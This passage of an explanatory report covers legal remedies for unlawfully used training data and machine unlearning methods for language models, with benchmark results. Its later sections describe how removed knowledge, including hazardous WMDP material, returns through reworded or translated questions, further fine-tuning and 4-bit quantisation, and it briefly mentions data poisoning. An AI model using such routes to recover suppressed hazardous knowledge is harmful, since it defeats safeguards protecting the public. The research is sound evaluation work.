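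His advice does not bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. If the judges follow him, the Munich appeal court will have to either rule on memorised lyrics without an answer from the Luxembourg court or refer the question to it.

### Pirated books in California

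In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a class action by authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy data but kept its models. It had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was permitted as fair use under American copyright law, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies.

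Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them, except those it had a legal duty to preserve. The settlement did not require it to destroy or retrain any Claude model, or to give up books it had bought and scanned. The settlement released only past claims and did not cover outputs, so authors can still sue over outputs that copy their work.

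The remedy addressed the wrong the judge had identified, which was how Anthropic obtained and kept the books. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work, so the judge never had to decide whether the weights were an infringing copy. Any passages a model had memorised could stay in its weights.

### Whether deleting a whole model is proportionate

Supporters of deleting models argue mainly that it deters violations. A company that deletes its data but keeps the model also keeps most of what it gained by breaking the law, and may treat a fine as a business expense. Ben Winters of EPIC welcomed the Rite Aid order for this reason, saying it should warn companies considering irresponsible uses. Deleting the model also seems simple, because nobody has to work out what the weights contain or whether a cheaper method of removal has worked.

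Whoever orders a model deleted has to decide what counts as the model, since the provider may also have fine-tuned versions, compressed copies, and newer models trained on its outputs. If the weights were published, other people's copies would survive. Courts can also be so slow that the provider is about to withdraw the model anyway, in which case losing it would hardly be a deterrent. By the time of the Munich ruling, GPT-4 was more than two and a half years old and OpenAI had released GPT-5.

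When a model that is still in use is deleted, much of the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong. If a court ordered the tenancy company to delete its model because of Ms Adler's article, tenants facing eviction would lose a source of advice, and the company, which has only one model, might close. A large provider could move its customers to another model the same day. The same order would therefore punish a small company far more severely than a large one, even if the large one had misused more data. Recalling a model under the AI Act could have similar effects.

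The case for deletion is strongest when the wrongly obtained data gave the model much of its value and using the model continues to harm the people concerned. Everalbum's facial recognition fits this fairly well. The case is weaker for nine songs in a general-purpose model, because the model would be almost as valuable without them and a licence or a reliable filter would remove most of the harm to the songwriters. Many cases will fall in between, and nobody can reliably measure how much of a model's value came from particular documents.

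A court could also give the provider a deadline to train a replacement without the data, require it to block the offending outputs in the meantime, and have it delete the old weights once the replacement is ready. Users would keep their service, and the provider would pay for the new training run. This seems better than immediate deletion in most cases, provided the provider's records are good enough to leave the right data out. American copyright law leaves room for this, since it allows a court to order some "other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies instead of destroying them.

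Payments can also provide some of the deterrence. Anthropic paid $3,000 a book, about a hundred times the price of a $30 hardback, so pirating the books cost far more than buying them would have. But payment works best for people who wanted to be paid. A patient whose medical records are in a model gains nothing from a fine that goes to the state, and may not want compensation if the company keeps the records.

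## How can learned information be removed from a model?

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics of nine songs in Germany but left its models intact. Ms Adler wants something similar from the tenancy company, which hopes to remove one news story while keeping its model. A provider in this position can retrain the model without the material, adjust the existing weights, or leave the weights alone and block the output. Most of these methods do not guarantee that the material has stopped influencing the model.

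### What counts as unlearning

Computer scientists define unlearning by comparison with a retrained reference model. Let *D* be the whole training set and *F* the forget set, the precisely listed data whose influence the provider wants to remove. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on *D* \ *F*, which is everything in *D* except *F*. It is the model the provider would have had if it had never used the forget set.

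Chance plays a part in training. The software usually starts from random weights and takes documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compared the probabilities of ending up with each possible model. Unlearning is exact if

Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) and Train(*D* \ *F*)

have the same probability distribution. In words, any given model is just as likely to result from training on everything and then unlearning *F* as from training without *F* in the first place.

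Providers can rarely achieve this for large models, so most researchers accept something close to it. Write *U* for the model after unlearning and *R* for the retrained reference. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] + δ and Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

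For example, let *S* be all the models that would describe Ms Adler as an evicted tenant, and suppose a retrained reference has a 1% chance of being one of them, by guesswork. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the unlearned model's chance is at most about 1.2%. With ε = 3 and the same δ, it could be as high as 20%, so a provider's promise of "approximate unlearning" guarantees very little unless it states ε and δ.

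The definition depends entirely on the list. If *F* contains the local news site's page but another site copied the story, a perfectly unlearned model may still repeat the story, because the retrained reference would too. The definition can also require more than a provider would like. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model has to stop reciting those solutions and, if they made it better at mathematics in general, also lose that improvement to the extent that the retrained reference lacks it.

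### Suppression, editing and refusal

Yoon and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers use "unlearning" for many techniques that are not designed to match a model retrained without the data. Suppression lowers the probability of certain outputs. Other techniques scramble the model's internal processing of a topic. Knowledge editing overwrites one association with another, as in the ROME method for changing a single fact. Refusal training teaches the model to answer "I don't know", and filters leave the model unchanged.

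After any of these methods is used, the tenancy chatbot's answers might no longer mention the eviction. An edited model might instead respond that Ms Adler moved out by choice, and a model trained to refuse might respond that it has no information about her, even though the article still influences its weights.

One objection is that most people only want the model to stop revealing the information. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is enough when the aim is only to control what users see, but not when someone is entitled to have the data's influence removed. Another objection is that retraining a leading model just for comparison is too expensive. They suggest using a stand-in and disclosing it, such as a copy of the weights saved before the disputed data was added, or a smaller model retrained without that data.

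*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) adopts the same formal definition of unlearning, but in practice it counts any technique that modifies the model's parameters and excludes filters. The stricter usage seems better for legal purposes, because almost any further training changes the weights, and a regulator can't tell from that change alone whether the data still affects the model.

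### Retraining, in full or from a saved copy

Full retraining gives exact unlearning by definition. The provider deletes *F* from the dataset *D* and runs the ordinary training procedure again, minimising the model's total error on *D* \ *F*. The guarantee covers only the documents in *F*. Removing even one page among billions takes about as much compute as training on the full dataset.

A provider that prepared for deletion can sometimes avoid retraining the model from scratch. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records the order of the documents, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment during training, and regularly saves the weights. To delete documents, the system returns to the last save before the model processed any of them and replays the rest of the run with blanks in their places. On Pythia 2.8B, an open model, deleting a random 5% of the examples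 produced exactly the same 2,775,208,960 weights as a separate run in which those examples had no influence on training.

These experiments also showed that the phrase "trained without the forget set" is ambiguous. An ordinary retraining run would close the gaps left by the removed documents, so the remaining documents would fall into different batches. When Abdullah X did this with a smaller model, the final weights differed in all four tests. Both runs fit the phrase, so a provider that claims an exact match has to specify which run it matched.

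The method cannot help with a model whose provider kept no such records, and it requires the same hardware and software. The experiments replayed further training of existing models on a single processor, a much smaller job than pre-training a leading model. The savings also shrink quickly as the number of deleted documents grows. If one deleted document appeared at a random point in the run, the provider has to replay half of the run on average. With 50 documents scattered at random, the earliest appears on average one fifty-first of the way through, so about 98% has to be replayed.

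### Training on separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a training method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) that limits in advance how far any document's influence can spread. The provider divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information exchanged between models during training. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and takes a vote or averages their probabilities. When someone asks for a deletion, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained the data.

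With 20 equal shards, deleting one item means retraining on one shard, which takes 5% of the work of a full run. Slicing reduces this further. The provider adds each shard's data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each addition, so it can restart from the last save made before the deleted item was added. With 50 slices per shard, the average work falls to about 3.4% of a full run.

The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. Each deletion has a 19 in 20 chance of missing any particular shard, so the chance that 50 random deletions all miss it is (19/20)<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. The expected share of shards that the provider must retrain is therefore

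1 − (1 − 1/20)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%.

With 20 shards, 10 deletions would affect about 40% of the shards, and 20 deletions would affect 64%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once a batch contains about three times as many requests as there are shards, or 60 requests in this case.

A provider that answered the 50 requests one at a time would do 50 retraining runs, each 5% of a full run, or two and a half full runs in total. Grouping the requests would reduce this to 92% of a full run. A provider with an ordinary model could also group the requests and retrain once, which would take one full run. Grouping is the cheapest way to make retraining affordable, but it removes most of the reason for having shards.

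Bourtoule and colleagues replied that real deletion requests are rare, perhaps one for every million items in a dataset. But at that rate, a language model trained on a billion documents would face 1,000 requests, almost certainly enough to affect all 20 shards. The provider could create thousands of shards, but each model would then learn from very little data.

SISA's guarantee is exact, because it retrains the affected models without the deleted data. However, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the standard proof assumes people choose what to delete without looking at the models. Ms Adler made her request because the chatbot told her story, so her choice depended on the random outcome of training, and the standard proof doesn't cover it. The paper shows how a variant of SISA that assigns data to the shards independently can obtain guarantees for such requests too.

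### Why sharding suits language models poorly

A model trained on one-twentieth of the data is usually worse than one trained on all of it. Bourtoule and colleagues found that using 20 shards reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, such as reading house numbers from photographs. On ImageNet, where a model sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, it reduced accuracy by about 19 points on one standard measure. A general-purpose language model has to learn far more than an ImageNet model, including facts and rare words that may appear in only a few shards.

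The system would also have to run 20 models to produce each word. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the provider would store 1,000 sets of weights. For models with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, that is about 140 terabytes. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider SISA rarely practical for modern language models because of this storage and the special training process it needs. A provider also cannot add shards to a model it has already trained.

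Text from the web is a further problem because people copy it. If ten sites carried Ms Adler's story, it would probably be in about eight of the 20 shards, and the provider would have to find every copy. The shards also have to stay separate after pre-training. If the provider saved money by training one smaller model to imitate the whole group, it would mix the shards' influences together again.

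A modular design may work better where the data has clear owners. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion weights and trains a component, called an expert, on its own data. The developers combine the experts into one system, and if a publisher's licence ended, they could leave out its expert. In a small-scale comparison, the combined system averaged 47.8 over eight scores, against 51.5 for a system trained on the combined data with twice the computation. Leaving out an expert would not help Ms Adler, because her story is one of the millions of pages used to train the public model or a publisher's expert.

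### Gradient ascent

Most attempts to remove information from an existing language model adjust its weights with further training. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It adjusts the weights to make the forget set less probable, by minimising

*L*<sub>GA</sub>(θ) = *E*<sub>F</sub>[log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)].

Here θ is the model's weights, π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model continues the text *x* with *y*, and *E*<sub>F</sub> is the average over the forget set. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) applied this method to chosen passages and reported little or no harm to the general abilities of larger models.

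Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Negative Preference Optimization*, that gradient ascent can quickly reduce a model to producing gibberish. Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of the probability of the passage to be forgotten, which has no minimum. The logarithm is about −4.6 at a probability of one in a hundred and −13.8 at one in a million, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights after the passage has become improbable, and every further step does more damage to everything else that depends on those weights.

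Unlearning also should not aim to reduce the probability of the removed text to zero. A model retrained without the Adler article would still assign fairly high probability to many of its phrases, because other reports about tenants use them. An unusually low probability for the article could even reveal that it had been in the training data. Marino and colleagues refer to this risk as the "Streisand effect", after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous.

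To limit the damage, developers usually add a second term that rewards the model for predicting other text correctly:

*L* = *L*<sub>GA</sub> + λ*L*<sub>retain</sub>, where *L*<sub>retain</sub> = −*E*<sub>retain</sub>[log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)].

The number λ sets the weight of this term. The average is taken over retained data, in practice usually a small sample of it, so the term protects only what that sample represents. Gradient ascent does not guarantee how close the result will be to the retrained reference, with or without this term.

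### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to ease off as a passage fades. They adapted it from a form of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and has no preferred ones. It minimises

*L*<sub>NPO</sub>(θ) = (2/β) · *E*<sub>F</sub>[log(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>)], where *r* = π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*).

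π<sub>0</sub> is the original model, before any removal, so *r* is the share of the passage's original probability that remains. The setting β controls how early the method eases off. At each step NPO changes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent would, but multiplies the change by

*w* = 2*r*<sup>β</sup> / (1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>).

With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1. It falls to about 0.18 when the passage has a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.02 when it has a hundredth. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays closer to 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

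Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple statistical model, the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. This guarantees slower damage in that simplified setting, but it does not show that a language model will end up close to its retrained reference. NPO's formula includes the original model, which had learned the forget set, but not the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues therefore class NPO as suppression, along with gradient ascent.

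### What mathematics can and cannot promise

There is a general reason to doubt that methods like these can match the retrained reference. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, considered two models trained on the same datasets in a different order. Their weights differ slightly, by Δ<sub>0</sub>. In a simplified linear model, applying *t* steps of gradient ascent to both turns this difference into

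Δ<sub>t</sub> = (*I* + *M*)<sup>t</sup> Δ<sub>0</sub>,

where *I* leaves the difference as it is and *M* depends on the forget set and the step size. The part of the difference that involves the forget set grows exponentially. If each step enlarged it by 5%, 100 steps would enlarge it about 130 times. The two models therefore cannot both stay close to a single reference.

Each model should arguably have its own reference, retrained in the same order as that model. Even then, at least one model must eventually miss its target, because the gap between the models keeps growing while the distance between the two references is fixed. A provider could stop early, but it would have no reference for deciding when.

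Yu and colleagues proved their result for gradient ascent in linear models. They then observed similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of NPO. Material from the last stage of training usually faded slowest, so if a company has just fine-tuned its chatbot on customers' messages, those messages may be the slowest to remove. The result does not apply to methods that also use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or have more access to the model or its data.

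Some of those methods do come with proofs, but for simpler models. They estimate how far the forget set pulled the weights and correct for it:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*.

Here *g* is the gradient of the error on the forget set, and *H* is a table of how the error on the retained data curves as the weights change. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, developed a version that needs only a small sample of the retained data. They proved that, under certain conditions, no method with the same information can have a better worst-case error rate for models that minimise squared error. Their proof requires far more examples than weights, and they aim to correct distorted models rather than protect privacy. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the full *H* would have about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries.

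A provider can also limit each record's influence from the start with differential privacy, which adds noise during training. Including or excluding any one record then changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is set in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this as a substitute for unlearning, because a model on which no record had any influence would learn nothing. The protection also weakens for groups of records. An ε of 0.1 for one record can become 5 for 50 records, which allows a factor of about 148, too loose a limit to offer much protection.

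### Scrambling internal representations

A provider may want to remove a model's knowledge of a whole dangerous field, such as biological weapons, rather than of particular documents. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of text about such a field. These representations are long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes and passes to the next. The method trains the model to produce unhelpful numbers for texts about the dangerous field and its usual numbers for everything else.

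The first version calculated a direction to push in by comparing the model's representations of "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" some topic. A better-known version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), simply uses a random direction, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains. Its objective has this form:

*L* = *E*<sub>forget</sub> ‖*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) − *c***u**‖² + α *E*<sub>retain</sub> ‖*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)‖².

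The first term measures how far the model's representation *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) of a dangerous text is from a fixed random vector **u**, scaled by *c*. The second measures how far its representation of a harmless text has moved from the original, *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*), and α sets the weight of this term. Training reduces both terms. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for any question about the dangerous field, so they have little information to use in an answer.

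The first version cut a small model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions almost to the level of guessing. Its developers chose research papers to represent the subject and did not need to know which documents the model had learned it from. The method therefore has no forget set in the strict sense and no retrained model to compare against, and it cannot guarantee that the knowledge is gone. Yoon and colleagues call the technique obfuscation. It would work poorly for Ms Adler, because scrambling every text with her name could also spoil answers about other people with the same name, and the article might still influence the model.

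### Filters on output

A filter works outside the model's weights. It can reject questions that contain a certain name, or check each answer against a list of forbidden passages before the user receives it. Lizzo and Heck describe a more elaborate technique that acts while the model generates text. Developers train a small assistant model to memorize the forget set, then subtract its scores for each possible next word from the main model's scores, so that words the assistant scores highly become less likely.

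A working filter for exact matches guarantees that the listed passages won't reach users through that system. It doesn't cover paraphrases, other products that use the same weights, or downloaded copies of the weights. A filter on a name blocks too much, as in the complaint about the public figure's date of birth.

A filter also needs a record of what to block. To stop the chatbot from naming Ms Adler, the tenancy company would have to keep her name on a list of people who asked it to forget them. It could store a coded fingerprint of the article instead of the text, but an ordinary fingerprint matches only exact copies.

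### What providers do in practice

The public record is patchy, but it suggests that providers rely on blocking outputs now, deleting source data, and keeping unwanted data out of later training, none of which removes anything from the weights of a finished model. For copyright, Marino and colleagues report that practitioners tend to favour instructions and moderation because approximate unlearning isn't good enough. Other examples are the output filters that developers favoured in the British consultation, Anthropic's promise to destroy its pirated books, and Apple's exclusion filters.

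For the tenancy company, this would mean adding a filter on the day it accepts Ms Adler's request, then deleting the article from its document store and training files. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that the same information may survive in search indexes, temporary copies and an assistant's stored memories, and can return from there after an update. The company's chat logs, for example, may contain the eviction story because the chatbot told it to users. If the company trains its next model on those logs, the model can learn the story again.

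If the company trains the next model from scratch without the article, copies of it or the logs, none of them will influence the new model, so this is as good as full retraining. It fails if the company starts from the old weights or trains the new model on the old one's answers, since either can carry over the influence. Until the replacement is ready, the filter is Ms Adler's only protection, so the company should tell her when to expect the new model.

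### Matching the method to the demand

Marino and colleagues set the GDPR aside and looked for duties under the AI Act that changing a model's weights could help meet. They found that the right test of success varies with the purpose. If mislabelled data is removed to make a medical system more accurate, the test is whether accuracy improves, and no proof is needed that all the data's influence has gone. Removing data won't correct a bias that arose because the training data left out some group of people.

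For copyright, they assume that removal can reduce the risk of further copies but can't undo a breach from training on a work whose owner had opted out. For hazardous knowledge, the model may combine harmless facts into a dangerous answer, and the same facts may be useful to doctors or security researchers. They also consider data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents that make a model misbehave. In that case the provider does need to remove the documents' influence, but finding all of them is hard and current methods mostly fail.

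| Legal demand | What has to change | Removal that could meet it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of personal data | Nobody can reasonably recover the person's data from the system or its weights | Delete the stored copies and filter outputs at once; then retrain, or replace the model with one trained without the data | Finding every copy; cheaper changes to the weights lack a guarantee |
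| Rectification | The system states the correct fact | Correct the documents that the search tool uses, or edit the fact in the weights; block the false claim if correction fails | The model may have invented the claim, so there may be no document to remove |
| Copyright | Users receive no unlawful copies; under the Munich ruling, the weights hold none either | A filter for outputs; retraining, or removal that the provider can show has worked, for the weights | Removal doesn't undo an earlier unlawful use of the work |
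| Bias | The system treats groups of people more equally | Retrain without the distorted data, or adjust the weights and measure the bias again | Removal can't supply data that was missing |
| Hazardous knowledge | The system gives no dangerous help | Filters, refusal training and scrambled representations, used together | No clear forget set; useful knowledge may go too |

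## Does the removal hold, and what does it cost?

Most methods for removing Ms Adler's story without retraining don't guarantee that it is gone, so the tenancy company would have to test the one it chose. Researchers test and compare removal methods with benchmarks, which are shared sets of data and questions. Four benchmarks from 2024 are still widely used, and they define success differently.

### How the main benchmarks score removal

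In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to remove what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The researchers could make a retrained reference with little compute, by fine-tuning the original model only on the pairs about the remaining authors.

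For each question about a removed author, TOFU calculates

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer),

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference. The test's p-value, which TOFU calls forget quality, is close to 0 if the two sets of ratios clearly differ. Zhang and colleagues, who developed NPO, count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This is a lenient standard when the forget set is small. Two authors provide only 40 questions, and with so few, the share of ratios below a given value can differ by about 30 percentage points between the two models without failing the test. With 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

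In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from real text instead of invented authors. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, and trained reference models without the forget set. Three of their six criteria reflect what a data owner would want. The model should not repeat the text, answer questions about it, or reveal through membership inference that it was in the training data. The other three are for the provider, who would want the model to keep its other knowledge and to cope with large forget sets and repeated requests.

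*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) covers 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, whom models learned about in pre-training. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about these people and 11,379 about neighbouring facts that the model should keep. Nobody can list every document from which a model learned about Stephen King, so RWKU has neither a forget set nor a retrained reference model.

*The WMDP Benchmark* covers hazardous knowledge. According to *TULIP* (2026), it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,987 concern cybersecurity, 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%.

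| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Main sign of success | Comparison with a retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Truth ratios like the reference's | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or novels | Low scores for repeating the text and answering questions about it | Only when testing whether the model reveals that the text was in its training data |
| RWKU | Facts about famous people | Low scores on questions about them | No |
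| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Accuracy near 25% | No |

Yoon and colleagues note that some later studies use TOFU's questions but not its reference model. A good result in those studies may therefore mean only that the model failed to answer.

### How a refusing model can beat the reference

Suppose the tenancy company tests its chatbot by asking for four facts from the Adler article: the year of the eviction, the landlord's reason, the form of the notice and the name of Ms Adler's lawyer. The original model gets all four right. A reference model retrained without the article gets two right by guessing, since landlords have to give notice in writing and often want a flat for their family. A third model refuses to answer anything.

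| Model | Correct answers | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 50 points |
| Retrained reference | 50% | 0 points |
| Model that refuses everything | 0% | 50 points |

Measured by its distance from the reference, the refusing model is no better than the original. If a low score counted as success, the refusing model would look perfect and the reference mediocre. A test of general ability would detect a model that refused every question, but not one that refused only questions containing Ms Adler's name.

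The MUSE results show the same pattern. On the news articles, the reference model scored 20.8 out of 100 for repeating the removed text and 33.1 for answering questions about it. Gradient ascent destroyed the model, which scored zero on both measures and on questions about articles it was supposed to keep.

Even a close match with the reference doesn't prove that the weights have lost anything. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), the ULD method achieved a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU's smallest task with almost no loss of other knowledge, while NPO lost an average of 17% of its general score across the three tasks. But ULD adjusts the output with an assistant model and leaves the main model's weights unchanged. The result is impressive for a provider that controls the whole system and keeps the assistant running.

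### Rewording and translation

Jin and colleagues tested whether models that failed a direct question would reveal the answer when asked in another way. They removed knowledge of 100 famous people from Llama 3 8B, one person at a time, and averaged the results. Besides direct questions, they used fill-in-the-blank sentences and nine kinds of altered question, including reworded, multiple-choice and translated ones.

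| Method | Score kept on direct questions | On altered questions | On sentences with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 41% | 60% | 46% |
| NPO | 27% | 32% | 39% |
| Training to refuse | 18% | 29% | 85% |

The percentages compare each model's score with its score before removal. Training to refuse looked best on direct questions, but the model still filled in blanks in sentences almost as well as before, because it had learned only to decline questions.

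The translated questions were in French, German and Spanish. Jin and colleagues do not list translation among the most effective alterations, but other research from 2024 recovered removed information by translating questions. The size of the risk is therefore unclear, but a company whose tenants write in Turkish or Arabic should test its chatbot in those languages as well as in German.

A newer method did little better on this benchmark. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) describes rewarding a model for answers that avoid a list of terms associated with each person. The model kept 98% of its general ability and became 12% more resistant to altered questions than the original. But the paper reports an unlearning effectiveness of only 11%, so the model kept its abilities partly because it had forgotten so little.

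### Further training

Providers often continue to train a model after release, which can bring removed information back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they were meant to forget, then tested them on other removed facts that can't be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on information learned in pre-training, which suggests that the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removing it.

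Deeb and Roger also warn that removal looks more robust when the model learned the information in a separate round of fine-tuning. TOFU and MUSE both add their material this way, so a method that does well on them may do worse on an article learned in pre-training, like the one the tenancy chatbot learned.

Further training can bring back removed facts even when the training data doesn't contain them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed ten TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. They then trained the model on harmless material and checked whether it could again give the authors' full names. Names returned under all three methods. SCRUB had suppressed them fastest, but the model treated with it recovered them completely.

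Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that such recovery depended more on the form of the sentences in the new material than on their topic, which earlier researchers had thought was what mattered. Similarly structured questions about other authors brought back more names than differently structured questions about the removed authors. They also re-ran an earlier experiment that seemed to show the importance of topic, and found that some sets of material had received more training than others. When they trained equally on each set, most of the advantage of on-topic material disappeared. In one test, even meaningless Latin filler worked about as well.

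This matters for ordinary providers because it can happen without an attacker. If the tenancy company removed the Adler story and then fine-tuned its chatbot on routine questions about other evictions, the story might return. Yoon, Hong and colleagues suggest rewriting the forget set in many different sentence forms before the removal. In their experiments, this consistently reduced recovery, made removal faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

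Some recovery might also occur even when the removal worked. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. Even the retrained reference gained some of the removed facts after further training, presumably because related facts made them easier to infer. A fair test should therefore give the reference the same extra training and count only what the unlearned model recovers beyond what the reference gains. Inference is less of a problem for the 88% figure, because Deeb and Roger chose facts that could not be inferred from one another.

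Newer methods hold up better under further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had initially forgotten almost exactly the same amount, and its own method consistently let less of the information return. Xu and colleagues describe PISCES, which edits the parts of a network associated with a concept. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it resisted recovery better than the methods its developers compared it with. But it depends on finding internal features that isolate the concept, which is probably much easier for a famous fictional character than for one tenant.

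A provider also needs to keep training its model on new subjects. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) notes that after removal, a model may keep its existing abilities but be unable to learn new tasks while the removed material stays forgotten. Tests should cover both the existing abilities and this later learning.

### Compression of the weights

Large models usually store each weight in 16 bits of memory. Providers and users often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to make a model cheaper to run. This rounding, called quantisation, can undo a removal.

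Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested versions of gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE's news articles (0.8 million tokens to forget) and Harry Potter books (1.1 million). With the methods that tried to protect other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of what they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. In one test on the books, it rose from 13% to 89%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

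The retrained reference models did not show this effect. Their scores for repeating the forget set fell slightly after compression to 4 bits, from 20.8 to 18.5 on the news and from 14.3 to 13.6 on the books. They had never learned the text, so rounding could not restore it.

The explanation is simple arithmetic. Rounding to *N* bits moves each weight to a nearby multiple of

Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2<sup>N−1</sup>.

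If the largest weight is 200, in arbitrary units, weights are rounded to multiples of 25 at 4 bits and of about 1.6 at 8 bits. If a removal method changes one weight from 3.0 to 4.2, both values round to zero at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to roughly 3.1 and 4.7, so the change survives. Removal methods deliberately make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model. *QUAIL* (2026) found that after standard removal methods, more than 99.9% of the weights had the same 4-bit value as before.

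Larger changes survive rounding but can do more harm. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues made larger changes to selected parts of the network, one model stopped repeating the Harry Potter books even after compression. But its score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness and to zero on factual questions. Other models in the same experiment were harmed much less, so the result depended heavily on the method and its settings.

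Two methods from 2026 deal with compression more successfully. *QUAIL* builds in a margin so that the effect of the removal survives rounding, and it greatly reduced recovery on the same news and book tests. After compression to 4 bits, MASC, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), scored 5.8 for repeating the news articles and 0.9 for repeating the books. The older methods that protected other knowledge scored between 17.9 and 75.6 on the books. MASC therefore seems to have solved this problem on these tests. But its scores are also well below those of the compressed reference models in the 2024 experiments, which suggests that it suppresses the text instead of matching a model that never learned it.

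### Loss of ability

On MUSE's news articles, the versions of gradient ascent and NPO designed to protect other knowledge still scored 17% to 50% below the reference on the articles they were meant to keep. One method avoided any loss, but it removed almost nothing.

The damage is usually worst for facts closely related to the removed material. In the TOFU experiments, one version of gradient ascent sharply reduced Llama 2's knowledge of the invented authors it was meant to remember. Its knowledge of real authors suffered less, and its general knowledge hardly changed. A general exam can therefore miss the damage. In RWKU, after NPO, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 65.7 to 64.8, while its score on closely related facts fell from 90.7 to 72.6. For the tenancy company, the facts most at risk would be those about other evictions, which its customers ask about.

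Hazardous knowledge may be easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows. Xu and colleagues tested ReGLU, which confines its changes to directions in the weights that matter little for retained material. They report that it cut Zephyr 7B's average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to 35.1%, while the model kept at least 95% of its original MMLU score. This is one of the better results on WMDP, but 35.1% is still clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. ReGLU also depends on sample data that represents both the hazardous subject and what the model should keep. WMDP's questions measure knowledge, so the result doesn't show how much practical help the model could still give.

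### Repeated requests

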